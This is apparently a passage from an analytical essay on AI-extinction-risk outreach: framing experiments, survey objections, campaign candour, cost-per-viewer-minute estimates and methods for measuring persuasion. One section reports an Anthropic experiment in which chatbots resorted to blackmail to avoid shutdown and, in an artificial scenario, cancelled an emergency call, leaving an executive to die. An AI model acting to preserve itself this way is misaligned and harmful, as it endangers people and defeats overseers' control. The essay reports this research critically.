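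The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
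| AI's capability of causing them, out of 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Their likelihood within ten years, out of 10 | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Their impact if they happened, out of 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many, one would expect three or four to look significant by chance alone, so they corrected for this, and the table is based on the corrected results. The fall in perceived impact is the only sign of distraction, and it did not reappear in the largest experiment. The paper's title slightly overstates this evidence, but in the text they say they found no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction distract people.

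Participants considered existential catastrophe less likely than immediate harms, but rated its impact about the same. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room to rate extinction higher than something already serious. The similar impact ratings also resemble scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond in much the same way to harms of very different sizes, which psychologists found when they asked people about drowning birds.

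Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. The experiments also could not test whether discussing extinction takes up time that legislators and editors would otherwise have spent on present harms. Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, now says it was wrong on both counts. In a comment quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Narayanan points out that campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order, even though they generally won't cooperate. This is a judgement about politics rather than an experimental result, but it carries extra weight because Narayanan is a sceptic.

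Campaigners who want to begin with jobs need to know the reverse, whether talk of nearer harms leaves people just as willing to worry about extinction. A commenter on the same post pointed out that the experiments do not show whether it does. Another recalled Yudkowsky's complaint that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had derailed work on the main danger.

### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

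Campaigners can also ask people directly why they disagree. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 CAIS statement on extinction, and 26% disagreed. The organisation then put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

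| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI will bring benefits | 9% |
| AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or autonomy to be dangerous | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |

The statement's wording probably provoked the most common objection. Many people disliked its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which they considered more serious. "It's not nuclear war bad," wrote one. Someone who gives this answer may still support laws on AI. Others named climate change as more urgent. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% compared with 28%), so students could be harder to recruit with a message about extinction.

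Most people who said AI was not yet a threat saw no need to explain why they could therefore ignore it. One mentioned having trouble getting Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation. They gave these answers in 2023, and AI systems have since become far more capable, so fewer people may find this reasoning convincing now. Campaigners usually respond with a frightening description of superintelligence, which does not address the belief that there will be plenty of time to deal with it. People who still believe this need to hear why governments would have to prepare before the danger is obvious.

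Some objections came from misunderstandings, such as the belief that AI can only do what people program it to do. Campaigners often focus on correcting these, but fewer than one in ten of those who disagreed said that people would stay in control. Better explanations of how engineers train AI would therefore address only a small share of the objections.

Most of these people found the danger unlikely, distant or less important than something else. Few sounded too frightened to think about extinction, although Trippenbach and colleagues' argument about the fear of death would suggest that many were. These answers aren't conclusive, because people do not always know why they hold an opinion, and Rethink Priorities warns that they may invent reasons afterwards. The sample also came from an online panel and was not weighted to match the population.

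A message about jobs avoids all the main objections only because it leaves out the claim people object to. Someone who hears it may agree with all of it and still think extinction from AI is absurd.

### Can nearer harms lead to the larger one?

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that campaigns about everyday harms can produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, they suggest that public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead governments to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The environmental movement grew similarly, from separate worries about air, wildlife and energy.

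Trippenbach and colleagues also point to internet searches, though they admit that search figures are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting activism. People rarely searched for "AI regulation" after the CAIS statement or the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, but searches rose in August 2025 after news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. A parent who searched for the term that month may have wanted to protect a child from chatbots without having any view on superintelligence.

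*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a more complete precedent. After the British schoolgirl Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had recommended to her. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. People began to blame the platforms' design as well as individual posts, and the campaign helped bring about Britain's Online Safety Act, which gives a regulator broad and expandable powers over technology companies.

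The Act is much wider than anything people called for in the first news stories, but it still deals with harm to internet users. It became law almost six years after Molly Russell's death, and anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot wait that long for a child safety law to expand to cover extinction risk.

Other campaigns have stayed within their original subject. In 2021, Meta proposed a huge data centre outside the Dutch town of Zeewolde. Residents and climate activists objected to its demand for electricity and to the secrecy of the negotiations. Meta abandoned the plan the following year, and the Netherlands restricted the largest data centres to two sites. Waging Nonviolence rightly presents this as one of the movement's clearest victories, but the new rules limit where companies may build, not which AI systems they may train. Waging Nonviolence (2025) had earlier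 described campaigns against particular AI harms, such as facial recognition, as "disparate and localized".

The main strategic objection to starting with nearer harms is that it can build support for policies that do nothing about superintelligence. A message about jobs builds support for policies such as retraining or a tax on automation, and a government can adopt both without restricting research on superintelligence. Companies can respond to worries about children by adding age checks, and to worries about a local reservoir by building their data centers elsewhere. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the benefits run mainly in one direction, because a halt to superintelligence would also give society time to deal with nearer harms, while dealing with those harms would not stop superintelligence.

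Some advice on communicating nearer harms could make the risk of extinction harder to explain. The FrameWorks Institute suggests emphasising that humans are involved in every step of designing and using AI, because this helps people see that they can influence it. That is sensible for a subject like biased hiring systems, but the argument about superintelligence depends on people losing that influence, and on engineers not fully understanding what they have trained. An audience that has learned to see people behind every decision an AI system makes will have to unlearn some of that to follow the argument.

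Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this, and say that campaigns could stall at symbolic measures such as age limits or provoke companies into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. They answer that campaigners must deliberately connect each nearer harm to the need for broader rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* likewise calls the overlap between policies on nearer harms and policies on extinction its least proven claim. None of these tests followed people who first heard about jobs or children to see whether they later supported limits on superintelligence. Campaigners would learn more from that experiment than from another ranking.

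### Candour

People who fear extinction but campaign about chatbots also have to consider whether they are misleading their audience. They can honestly start with a nearer harm if they go on to state their main concern, just as a doctor may begin with the symptom a patient has noticed before giving the diagnosis. If they never state it, listeners are left with a false idea of what the campaign is for.

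Those who favour speaking of nearer harms can reply that a candid speaker who opens with extinction and loses the audience has informed no one. Many people who worry about superintelligence also care about jobs and children, and they have every right to say so. Public money and political attention should arguably go first to what voters consider important.

MIRI takes the opposite view, partly because it thinks audiences can tell when someone is managing them. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote openly, in a paper that addresses its readers as members of the AI safety community, that campaigners cannot effectively engage people on existential risk and should therefore use nearer harms. An opponent can quote this at any public meeting where a campaigner has talked only about jobs, and the audience might then wonder whether the campaigner cared about jobs at all.

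Allies have even more reason to want an honest account. Suppose a trade union joins a campaign because it wants to protect its members, while the organisers mainly want safety tests for advanced AI. If the government offers the tests without protection for workers, the organisers may accept and the union will feel used. The union could equally settle for a retraining fund and leave the organisers without the tests. They can still work together if each knows what the other wants and they have agreed which offers to refuse.

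A speaker can be open about extinction without opening with it. The script that Engagious recommends moves from present problems to a possible threat to humanity. Someone who wants a worldwide halt could also tell a worried worker that jobs matter and that a halt would slow job losses, but that extinction is the speaker's greatest fear. The worker can then decide whether to support the halt for either reason.

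Campaigners can also divide the work according to what they care about. Unions can speak about jobs, parents about children and MIRI about extinction, and none of them has to pretend to have a different concern. An organisation that exists to prevent extinction but campaigns only about harms from chatbots does not fit this arrangement unless it tells people why it exists.

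## How many people does outreach reach, and at what cost?

Campaigners have tried to reach the public through a book, a documentary, advertisements and, increasingly, payments to people who already make popular videos. Most publish how many people they reached, but few publish what it cost. The counts are hard to compare because someone who reads a book gives it far more attention than someone who clicks on a video.

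### The book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*IABIED*) was number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. There seems to be no public figure for copies sold, and a place on the list only shows how a book did against others that week. One commenter, noticing how few Amazon reviews the book had, asked what the ranking really meant. Another replied that bookshops probably order more copies of a book on the list. People who already agreed with the book probably bought many of the early copies, since the post says that Yudkowsky, Soares and much of their community had tried very hard to get it onto the list.

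Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Paul Wood called it an important book in *The Spectator*, and Kevin Canfield recommended it in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker called it "tendentious and rambling" and found no scientific case in it, though he accepted that the authors were sincere. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent. Readers of a hostile review learn that the argument exists, but probably not why anyone believes it.

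Before the book came out, the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that MIRI and its more cautious allies each believe their own style also works better as publicity. The book's success doesn't show which side is right, because nobody published a moderate version to compare it with.

The book's publicity probably brought the argument to more people than the book itself did. MIRI reported in December 2025 that the two authors' interviews and appearances had received millions of views, and that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. Without cost or sales figures, outsiders can't calculate the cost per reader. The closest published figures cover all of MIRI, which expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026.

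MIRI has kept trying to reach more readers. By the summer of 2026 the book was on sale in seven other languages, and later that year MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies. But it also decided to produce less new material and help others use its existing material, because it thought people were more receptive to the warning when it came from sources they already trusted.

### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows its co-director, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father and wants to know what AI will do to his child's world. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. According to The Numbers' box-office page *The AI Doc* (2026), the film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $646,020 in its first weekend. Takings fell by 61% the following weekend and had reached a total of $1,271,825 by 9 April.

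MIRI, which had urged its supporters to help make the release a success, later reported that the film sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days. The film's makers told MIRI that this was more than an average documentary sells in its entire run. That still averages only about ten tickets per cinema per day, and the trailer had more than 70 views for every ticket sold. MIRI conceded that the film had not reached "a critical mass".

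Streaming has made the film much easier to see. It reached Peacock by the summer, and Netflix and other services by September. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it conveniently. That figure includes everyone who could watch the film, even if they haven't, and the organisation has an interest in promoting it because three of its founders appear on screen. A streaming documentary can't count on the audience that *The Day After* drew in a single evening, when Americans had only a few channels to choose from.

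People who do watch hear from those who fear AI, then from those who are excited about it, and the heads of several AI companies also appear, so the film is not a simple warning about extinction. Roher also interviewed the linguist Emily Bender, who was unhappy with the result. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call it "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety", meaning that the frightened and the enthusiastic both exaggerate what AI can do. A campaigner who counts the film's viewers as people reached is counting people who heard both sides and may have left the cinema more hopeful than when they went in.

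### Paying people who already have an audience

ControlAI's results show why campaigners began to pay video makers. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel run by the writer Hank Green, which received 1.8 million.

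ControlAI's fees are not listed with these numbers, so the cost per view is unknown. The Future of Life Institute is more open about its budget. The application form for its digital media programme gives planned spending of $100,000 a month, and the programme had funded 30 projects by April 2026.

Other organisations train creators. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley brought together about a dozen people, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. At least 60% of what they published during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% women, with many viewers in the African diaspora. She said they might otherwise hear nothing from this part of the AI world.

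However, Oganah mostly talks about AI and work, which the fellowship's rule allows. Some videos that AI safety groups pay for also leave out the most serious warnings and cover subjects such as how fast AI is improving. Total views of sponsored videos therefore overstate how many people have heard that AI could cause extinction.

Presenters do not necessarily share their sponsor's opinion. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously and has interviewed a co-author of MIRI's book without payment. His doubts may make him more believable to viewers who share them. But viewers may mistake the episode for Green's own warning, which is one reason to be clear about who paid for it.

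### Saying who paid

American consumer rules require people who are paid to endorse a product to disclose the payment clearly. The rules are about commerce, and it is uncertain how far they apply when a nonprofit pays someone to explain a danger or support a policy. YouTube separately requires creators to declare paid promotion, and it then shows viewers a short notice at the start of the video.

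Such notices work best for a single sponsored video. A creator who receives a grant, or joins a fellowship on condition that most of their videos are about AI, may never make an individually sponsored video. Viewers would still want to know about the money, because it helps explain why someone who used to review novels is now talking about AI. The creator could disclose the funding in the video and say whether the funder chose the topic or approved the script.

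Viewers often miss a written label. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people an online news article that was really an advertisement, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as an advertisement. Those who did thought less of the article. So disclosure hurts a campaigner, at least in the short run.

Hiding who funds outreach can do more damage than disclosing it. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that a programme aligned with the Democratic Party was paying political influencers up to $8,000 a month under contracts that restricted what they could reveal about the funding. The organisers disputed this account, but for weeks people discussed the money instead of the videos. AI safety groups are especially vulnerable to such stories because their opponents already describe them as a network of wealthy donors.

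### Advertisements

Campaigners can also advertise directly instead of working through a creator. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a fundraising page by two linked groups with unpaid staff, describes Reddit advertisements written as long posts about extinction from AI. About 5% of the people who saw one clicked on it, compared with the 0.2 to 0.6% that the groups give as normal for Reddit. Each click cost at least 10 cents but less than 50 cents, so $1,000 would buy between 2,000 and 10,000 clicks.

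These figures come from an appeal for donations, and "as little as" describes the best advertisement rather than the typical one. A click rate of 5% still suggests that many people on Reddit are curious about the subject, but it doesn't show that they read to the end. Someone who clicks on a post saying that AI might kill everyone could be worried, amused, or keen to argue in the comments. The groups also report that 75% of the votes on these posts were favourable, but people who vote on an advertisement are a small and unusual part of those who see it.

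### Minutes per dollar

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put such efforts on a common scale, starting with YouTube channels. They had noticed that donors who expect careful cost comparisons from health charities rarely ask for them from AI safety groups. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which they divided by cost:

(views × length in minutes × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost in dollars

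The first three quantities give the total time people spent watching. YouTube publishes view counts and video lengths, and some creators supplied their own watch-time data. For the other creators, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video.

One commenter estimated the viewing time per dollar for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. The film had 507,000 views at the time. If viewers watched a third of it on average, they spent 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes on it. The film's cost was unknown, so the commenter substituted the $20,000 prize it had won, which gives about 228 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. If Shepherd spent only $10,000, which is possible, the result doubles.

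| Way of getting attention | Minutes per dollar, before adjustment |
|---|---|
| *Writing Doom*, at a cost of $20,000 | 228 |
| Newspaper and magazine articles placed by a nonprofit | 254 |
| Paying people $6 an hour to watch | 10 |
| Advertising an existing video on YouTube | 8 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |

The $6 wage is roughly the average income worldwide. The figure for articles comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has tried to inform the public through traditional media. It assumed readers spent about one minute on a short article and two on a long one. It estimated readership mostly from circulation figures. Its founder admitted this estimate might be too high, since many people who buy a newspaper skip any given article. The last three rows leave out the cost of making something to watch.

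Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, or about two and a half to five hours. Cheap videos were not always the best value. *AI in Context*, a channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spent about $126,000 on one video, including staff time, and still did well because so many people watched it. Rational Animations had more views than any other channel on the list but came eighth, because it had spent about $4.4 million.

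### How much depends on judgement

The other three factors are matters of opinion. The audience factor is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for viewers who have more influence or are more likely to do something useful. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers to cover AI safety. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

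Because three such judgements are multiplied together, different scores can produce very different answers. The three sets of scores below for *Writing Doom* are invented, but all fall within the ranges that Abramovitch and Chen considered normal.

| Evaluator's view of the film | Audience | Fidelity | Alignment | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle viewers and a muddled message | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 23 |
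| Fairly useful viewers and a decent message | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 456 |
| Future researchers and an excellent message | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2,738 |

The highest result is 120 times the lowest, though the film, its viewers and its cost are the same.

A dispute between Trazzi and Abramovitch followed this pattern. Trazzi, the hunger striker, also posts clips about AI on TikTok, and objected that Abramovitch had underestimated their watch time by a factor of about ten. On Trazzi's corrected numbers, people had watched 4.15 million minutes of clips that Abramovitch estimated had cost $26,000, or 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch had given the clips a combined quality score of 0.1, which makes 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, far below the good channels. Trazzi first gave them a 2, then halved it to 1 after another commenter doubted that anything on TikTok deserved such a high fidelity score. With a score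 of 1, the clips stay at 160 adjusted minutes per dollar, level with the good channels.

Even estimating the costs required judgement. Abramovitch counted unpaid time at the rate a creator would normally charge, because nobody works unpaid forever. He put Miles's costs at $1 million for ten years of work, although Miles had received only about $300,000 in grants. He also left out popular videos about AI that Miles had made for another channel, Computerphile. Miles calculated that counting only the grants and including those videos would make his work 12 to 15 times as cost-effective. That seems too generous, since it treats his unpaid years as free and ignores whatever Computerphile spent, but it shows how unreliable the rankings are.

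The audience factor has a more basic problem, which is that the right weights depend on the campaign's goal. Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers a score of 12, the highest on the list, after asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. They all mentioned Miles first, and three said that they worked in the field because of his videos. Most of those asked were at two gathering places in San Francisco that are popular with people interested in AI. Abramovitch also suggested income as a rough guide, which would make an average American count as about seven average people. Such weights may be reasonable for recruiting researchers. For a campaign that wants voters to support a law, a retired bus driver counts as much as a student at MIT, and most of the differences between audience scores would disappear.

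### Minutes, actions and the already convinced

Several commenters thought minutes were the wrong thing to count, however they were weighted. A hundred million people who each watch two minutes produce 200 million minutes, while four million who each watch an hour produce 240 million, so the smaller audience scores higher. One commenter preferred the larger audience because the most important points usually come first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less, and that he would choose the hour-long video if it had five or six million viewers. He accepted that each extra minute is worth somewhat less than the one before, but thought the difference was small enough to ignore.

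Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and no other channel had more than 36. The finding that short clips are poor value depends largely on counting minutes rather than views.

Trazzi (2025) argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that donors who want people to act should count actions. His best example is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video by the small channel Siliconversations. It urged viewers to email their representatives through a tool that ControlAI had built. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, led to far fewer emails. He thinks the smaller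 video did better because the request was its whole subject rather than a link underneath the video.

Two videos are a small sample, and people who choose to watch a small channel about AI may be more likely to send an email than the average viewer. Counting emails would also undervalue a video that makes someone curious for the first time. Trazzi himself warned that this measure could be short-sighted, because people may take years to change careers. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act, and by scores for originality and for filling a neglected gap. Those scores would make the estimate even more subjective.

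Low-cost views can also come from people who are already persuaded. Trazzi suspects that many viewers subscribe to all the AI safety channels, so five videos on the same scenario may mostly reach the same people. Dickens suggested a rough correction. If a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, an evaluator could count only the extra 90,000 as new people. Abramovitch answered that repeated exposure has value, since people often follow a subject for one to three years before they change careers because of it. This is another good argument for recruitment, but not for a campaign meant to tell people something new to them.

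Paid promotion causes a similar problem. Trazzi pointed out that some podcasts have thousands of views but hardly any likes, a sign that advertising brought in viewers who did not care for them. Abramovitch had no objection to advertising as long as the spending on it is included in the costs. Including it corrects the cost figure, but the calculation still gives a minute watched by someone who chose the video the same weight as a minute watched by someone waiting for a different video to start.

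Abramovitch and Chen presented their work as a first attempt, published the spreadsheet so that others could change the scores, and said it should not cause large shifts in funding. That level of confidence is about right. Donors can use the calculation to spot large differences, such as the gap between a good channel and a Super Bowl advertisement, but not to choose between two good channels. It includes only channels that survived long enough for someone to think of them, so a donor who funds new ones should expect a lower average return. It also doesn't measure whether viewers changed their beliefs, which would take a survey or an experiment.

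### From "blackmail" to "murder"

The pursuit of views can also change what people learn. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic found that a chatbot might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first. Spartz then found another detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video then got 10 million views.

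The new title had a basis in the research. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, many AI models cancelled an emergency call and left a trapped executive to die. But the scenario was artificial and gave the models few options, and no real person was in danger. The researchers said that they had not seen such behaviour in real use. Viewers who watch the whole video can learn this if Spartz explains it, but people who see only the title may conclude that an AI system has killed somebody.

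Far more people see a video's title than watch the video. YouTube has said that for half of all channels, viewers click on 2% to 10% of the titles and preview images they are shown. At a rate of 5%, a video with 10 million views would have had its title shown about 200 million times, though often to the same people. Abramovitch and Chen's formula doesn't account for this exposure, because it applies the fidelity score only to minutes watched. A misleading title on a careful video would raise the number of views without any penalty in the calculation.

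Spartz believes the word "murder" revived the video, and he told the creators in Berkeley about it as an example of good framing. Nobody can be sure he is right, since YouTube's recommendations can revive an old video for other reasons. Still, creators who depend on views have a strong incentive to copy him. A sponsor who pays for reach could counter this by reviewing the title as well as the script, and by refusing any title that would mislead someone who never clicks.

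## How can anyone tell whether outreach changed minds?

Viewer-minutes can't show whether a message persuaded anyone. Researchers can only learn that by asking people questions or observing what they do. In December 2025, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure its communications. It had some encouraging signs that its book was working. Friends and strangers seemed more aware of the danger, and several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. But people who talk to MIRI's staff usually know what the staff hope to hear, which may affect what they say.

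### Why there is no benchmark

A campaign about AI risk ultimately aims to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Researchers therefore measure things that might help prevent one, such as what people believe, which laws they support and whether they write to a politician.

News coverage also changes what people think about AI risk. In December 2022 and April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory asked survey participants to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Before participants had seen any message, 6.9% named AI in December and 12.3% in April. The comparison is rough because the December study included Dutch people and the April study only Americans. But ChatGPT received heavy news coverage in those months, and people running a campaign at the same time could easily have attributed the rise to their own work.

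Researchers also have no agreed scale. Some ask for the probability of extinction, some ask how concerned people are, and others ask whether people agree with the CAIS statement. Agreement with that statement varies widely between groups. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with it and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Without a common scale, there is no typical effect against which to judge a campaign that raises concern by six points.

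A Berkeley student who asked for $14,800 on the funding site Manifund complained that donors spend millions on AI safety communication but "lack a consistent way to measure" which efforts change minds. The student planned to invite 80 people to eight watch parties, study how well they understood the videos and how curious they became, and use the results to develop a better measure than viewer-minutes. This would measure more than attention, but people who attend a watch party about AI safety in Berkeley are probably a poor guide to how others would respond.

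### Asking people whether they changed

The cheapest method is to show people a message and ask whether it changed their minds. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts. One reported experts' concerns, and another explained how AI systems can take goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The last told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

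Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that influencing public opinion is "highly tractable".

There are several reasons to doubt this. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had already heard months of conversation about AI risk. Three of the answer options meant "more concerned" and only one meant "less". There was no control group that answered the questions without reading a text. Wilson also cites a moderate effect size as evidence that the texts changed people's concern, but that statistic measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It would be zero if all four texts had worked equally well, or if none had worked at all. The story about losing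 control scored highest, but the differences between the texts could be due to chance.

People are bad at reporting how their opinions have changed, even when the options are balanced and the sample is made up of strangers. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) argue that many people, when asked how their opinion has changed, report what their opinion is instead. In 2017 a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a candidate for the Senate, and 29% said more likely. Most of these voters probably meant that they supported Moore anyway.

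Graham and Coppock tested such questions against randomised experiments. In one case, participants read about a Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him. But in the randomised experiment, learning of the accusation made almost no difference to Democrats' support, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Republicans' support fell by two points on a seven-point scale, although most Republicans who were asked directly said the accusation made no difference. Across 20 comparisons, answers to the direct question indicated the wrong direction of effect 12 times.

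Someone who told Wilson that a text had made them "much more concerned" may therefore have meant only that AI worries them. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, then asking what they would have said without the information. This method got the direction wrong in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. It also gives smaller estimates of change. When the polling company SurveyMonkey asked people directly about a new Covid variant, 39% said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% under the alternative wording (*How to ask about attitude change*).

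### Asking before and after

A pre/post survey asks people the same questions before and after they see a message, so they don't have to remember or imagine their earlier opinion. The Existential Risk Observatory used this method to test articles and videos about AI risk on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, with 50 people for each item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

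In the April 2023 follow-up, 350 Americans each saw one of seven items. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, more than any other item, while a second *TIME* article raised it by about 4. All participants were paid, so the result doesn't show how people who chose to read Yudkowsky's article reacted to it.

The Observatory also counted how many people named AI as a possible cause of extinction, or ranked it higher, after seeing an item. The share was highest for *The Economist*, at 52%, and lowest for two items from Fox News, at about 30% each. This may be because trusted outlets persuade more people, as the Observatory suggests, but the items also differed in content and length. With 50 people per item, each percentage also has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The measure counts only people whose answers moved towards AI, so it would show an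 effect even if some people changed their answers at random.

Asking twice also gives people a strong hint. Someone who reads an article about AI wiping out humanity and then has to list possible causes of extinction can easily guess which one the researchers have in mind. When people change their answers because they sense what a researcher or speaker hopes to hear, the change is called a demand effect.

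Kestin and Soares's in-person survey at Harvard in March 2026 had the same problem. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered an anonymous poll both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

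Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Newcomers to the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

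Other research makes this pattern plausible. In *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, Broockman and Kalla report that messages had more influence when voters knew less about the candidate, based on four experiments with 113,742 people. However, the Harvard organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have realised how little they knew before, which would put those who moved most into the "a little" row. The fall in the bottom row is very weak evidence because only two of the ten experts moved.

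The sizes of the changes are also approximate. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. An estimate that rose from 59% to 61% would move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range and count as a 20-point increase. This is why the median could rise from 50% to 70% while the average rose by only about 6 points.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the overall rise, but the survey can't show that Soares's argument caused it. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed if people had spent an hour thinking about AI without hearing him. Soares and the moderator also wrote the study. Anonymity made it easier to disagree with them, but some people may still have wanted to be agreeable.

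Self-selection limits the result further. People came because the topic interested them, and only half of them answered both polls. Forty answered only the first, and they would include anyone who found the talk unconvincing and left early. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations. At the next sold-out talk, the organisers could assign the last hundred seats by lottery and also poll the people who missed out.

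### Adding a control group and waiting

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to see the message or not. News, repeated questions and extra time to think then affect both groups about equally, so a difference between them is probably due to the message. Researchers often give the control group something unrelated to watch or read, so that both groups have a similar experience.

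Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, show how such a study can also measure whether persuasion lasts. They randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to watch an unrelated video, to watch a teacher argue for three minutes that undocumented students should pay the lower in-state college tuition, or to discuss the subject with a chatbot. They questioned participants immediately afterwards and again five weeks later.

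The teacher's video shifted opinion by 0.349 points on a five-point scale at first, and 0.196 points of that shift (about 56%) remained after five weeks. The chatbot's effect was about as large and faded at the same rate. With only two measurements, we can't tell whether the remaining effect would last or keep fading. Roniger ran a randomised experiment on fearful and hopeful articles about AI but questioned people only right after they had read them, so the effects may have been much smaller a month later.

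A control group does not remove demand effects, because only the people who see the message can guess its purpose. But these effects may be smaller than critics fear. In survey experiments, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) told some participants what result the researchers expected and found that this made little difference, even when they offered some of them money to answer accordingly. Those participants were alone at their computers, though, and someone in a lecture hall with the speaker may feel more pressure to agree.

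Researchers can also reduce demand effects by measuring actions that require participants to give money or make an effort. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured real donations to Save the Children in one experiment. In the others, people in Britain rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, while a control group chatted about something neutral. Compared with that group, ordinary people shifted their partners' ratings by 4.7 points, and coached elite debaters shifted them by 9.7. AI systems shifted ratings more than any group of humans did. These figures give a rough idea of what a good one-to-one conversation can achieve, although opinions about a policy may shift more or less easily than estimates of extinction risk.

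### What size of effect to expect

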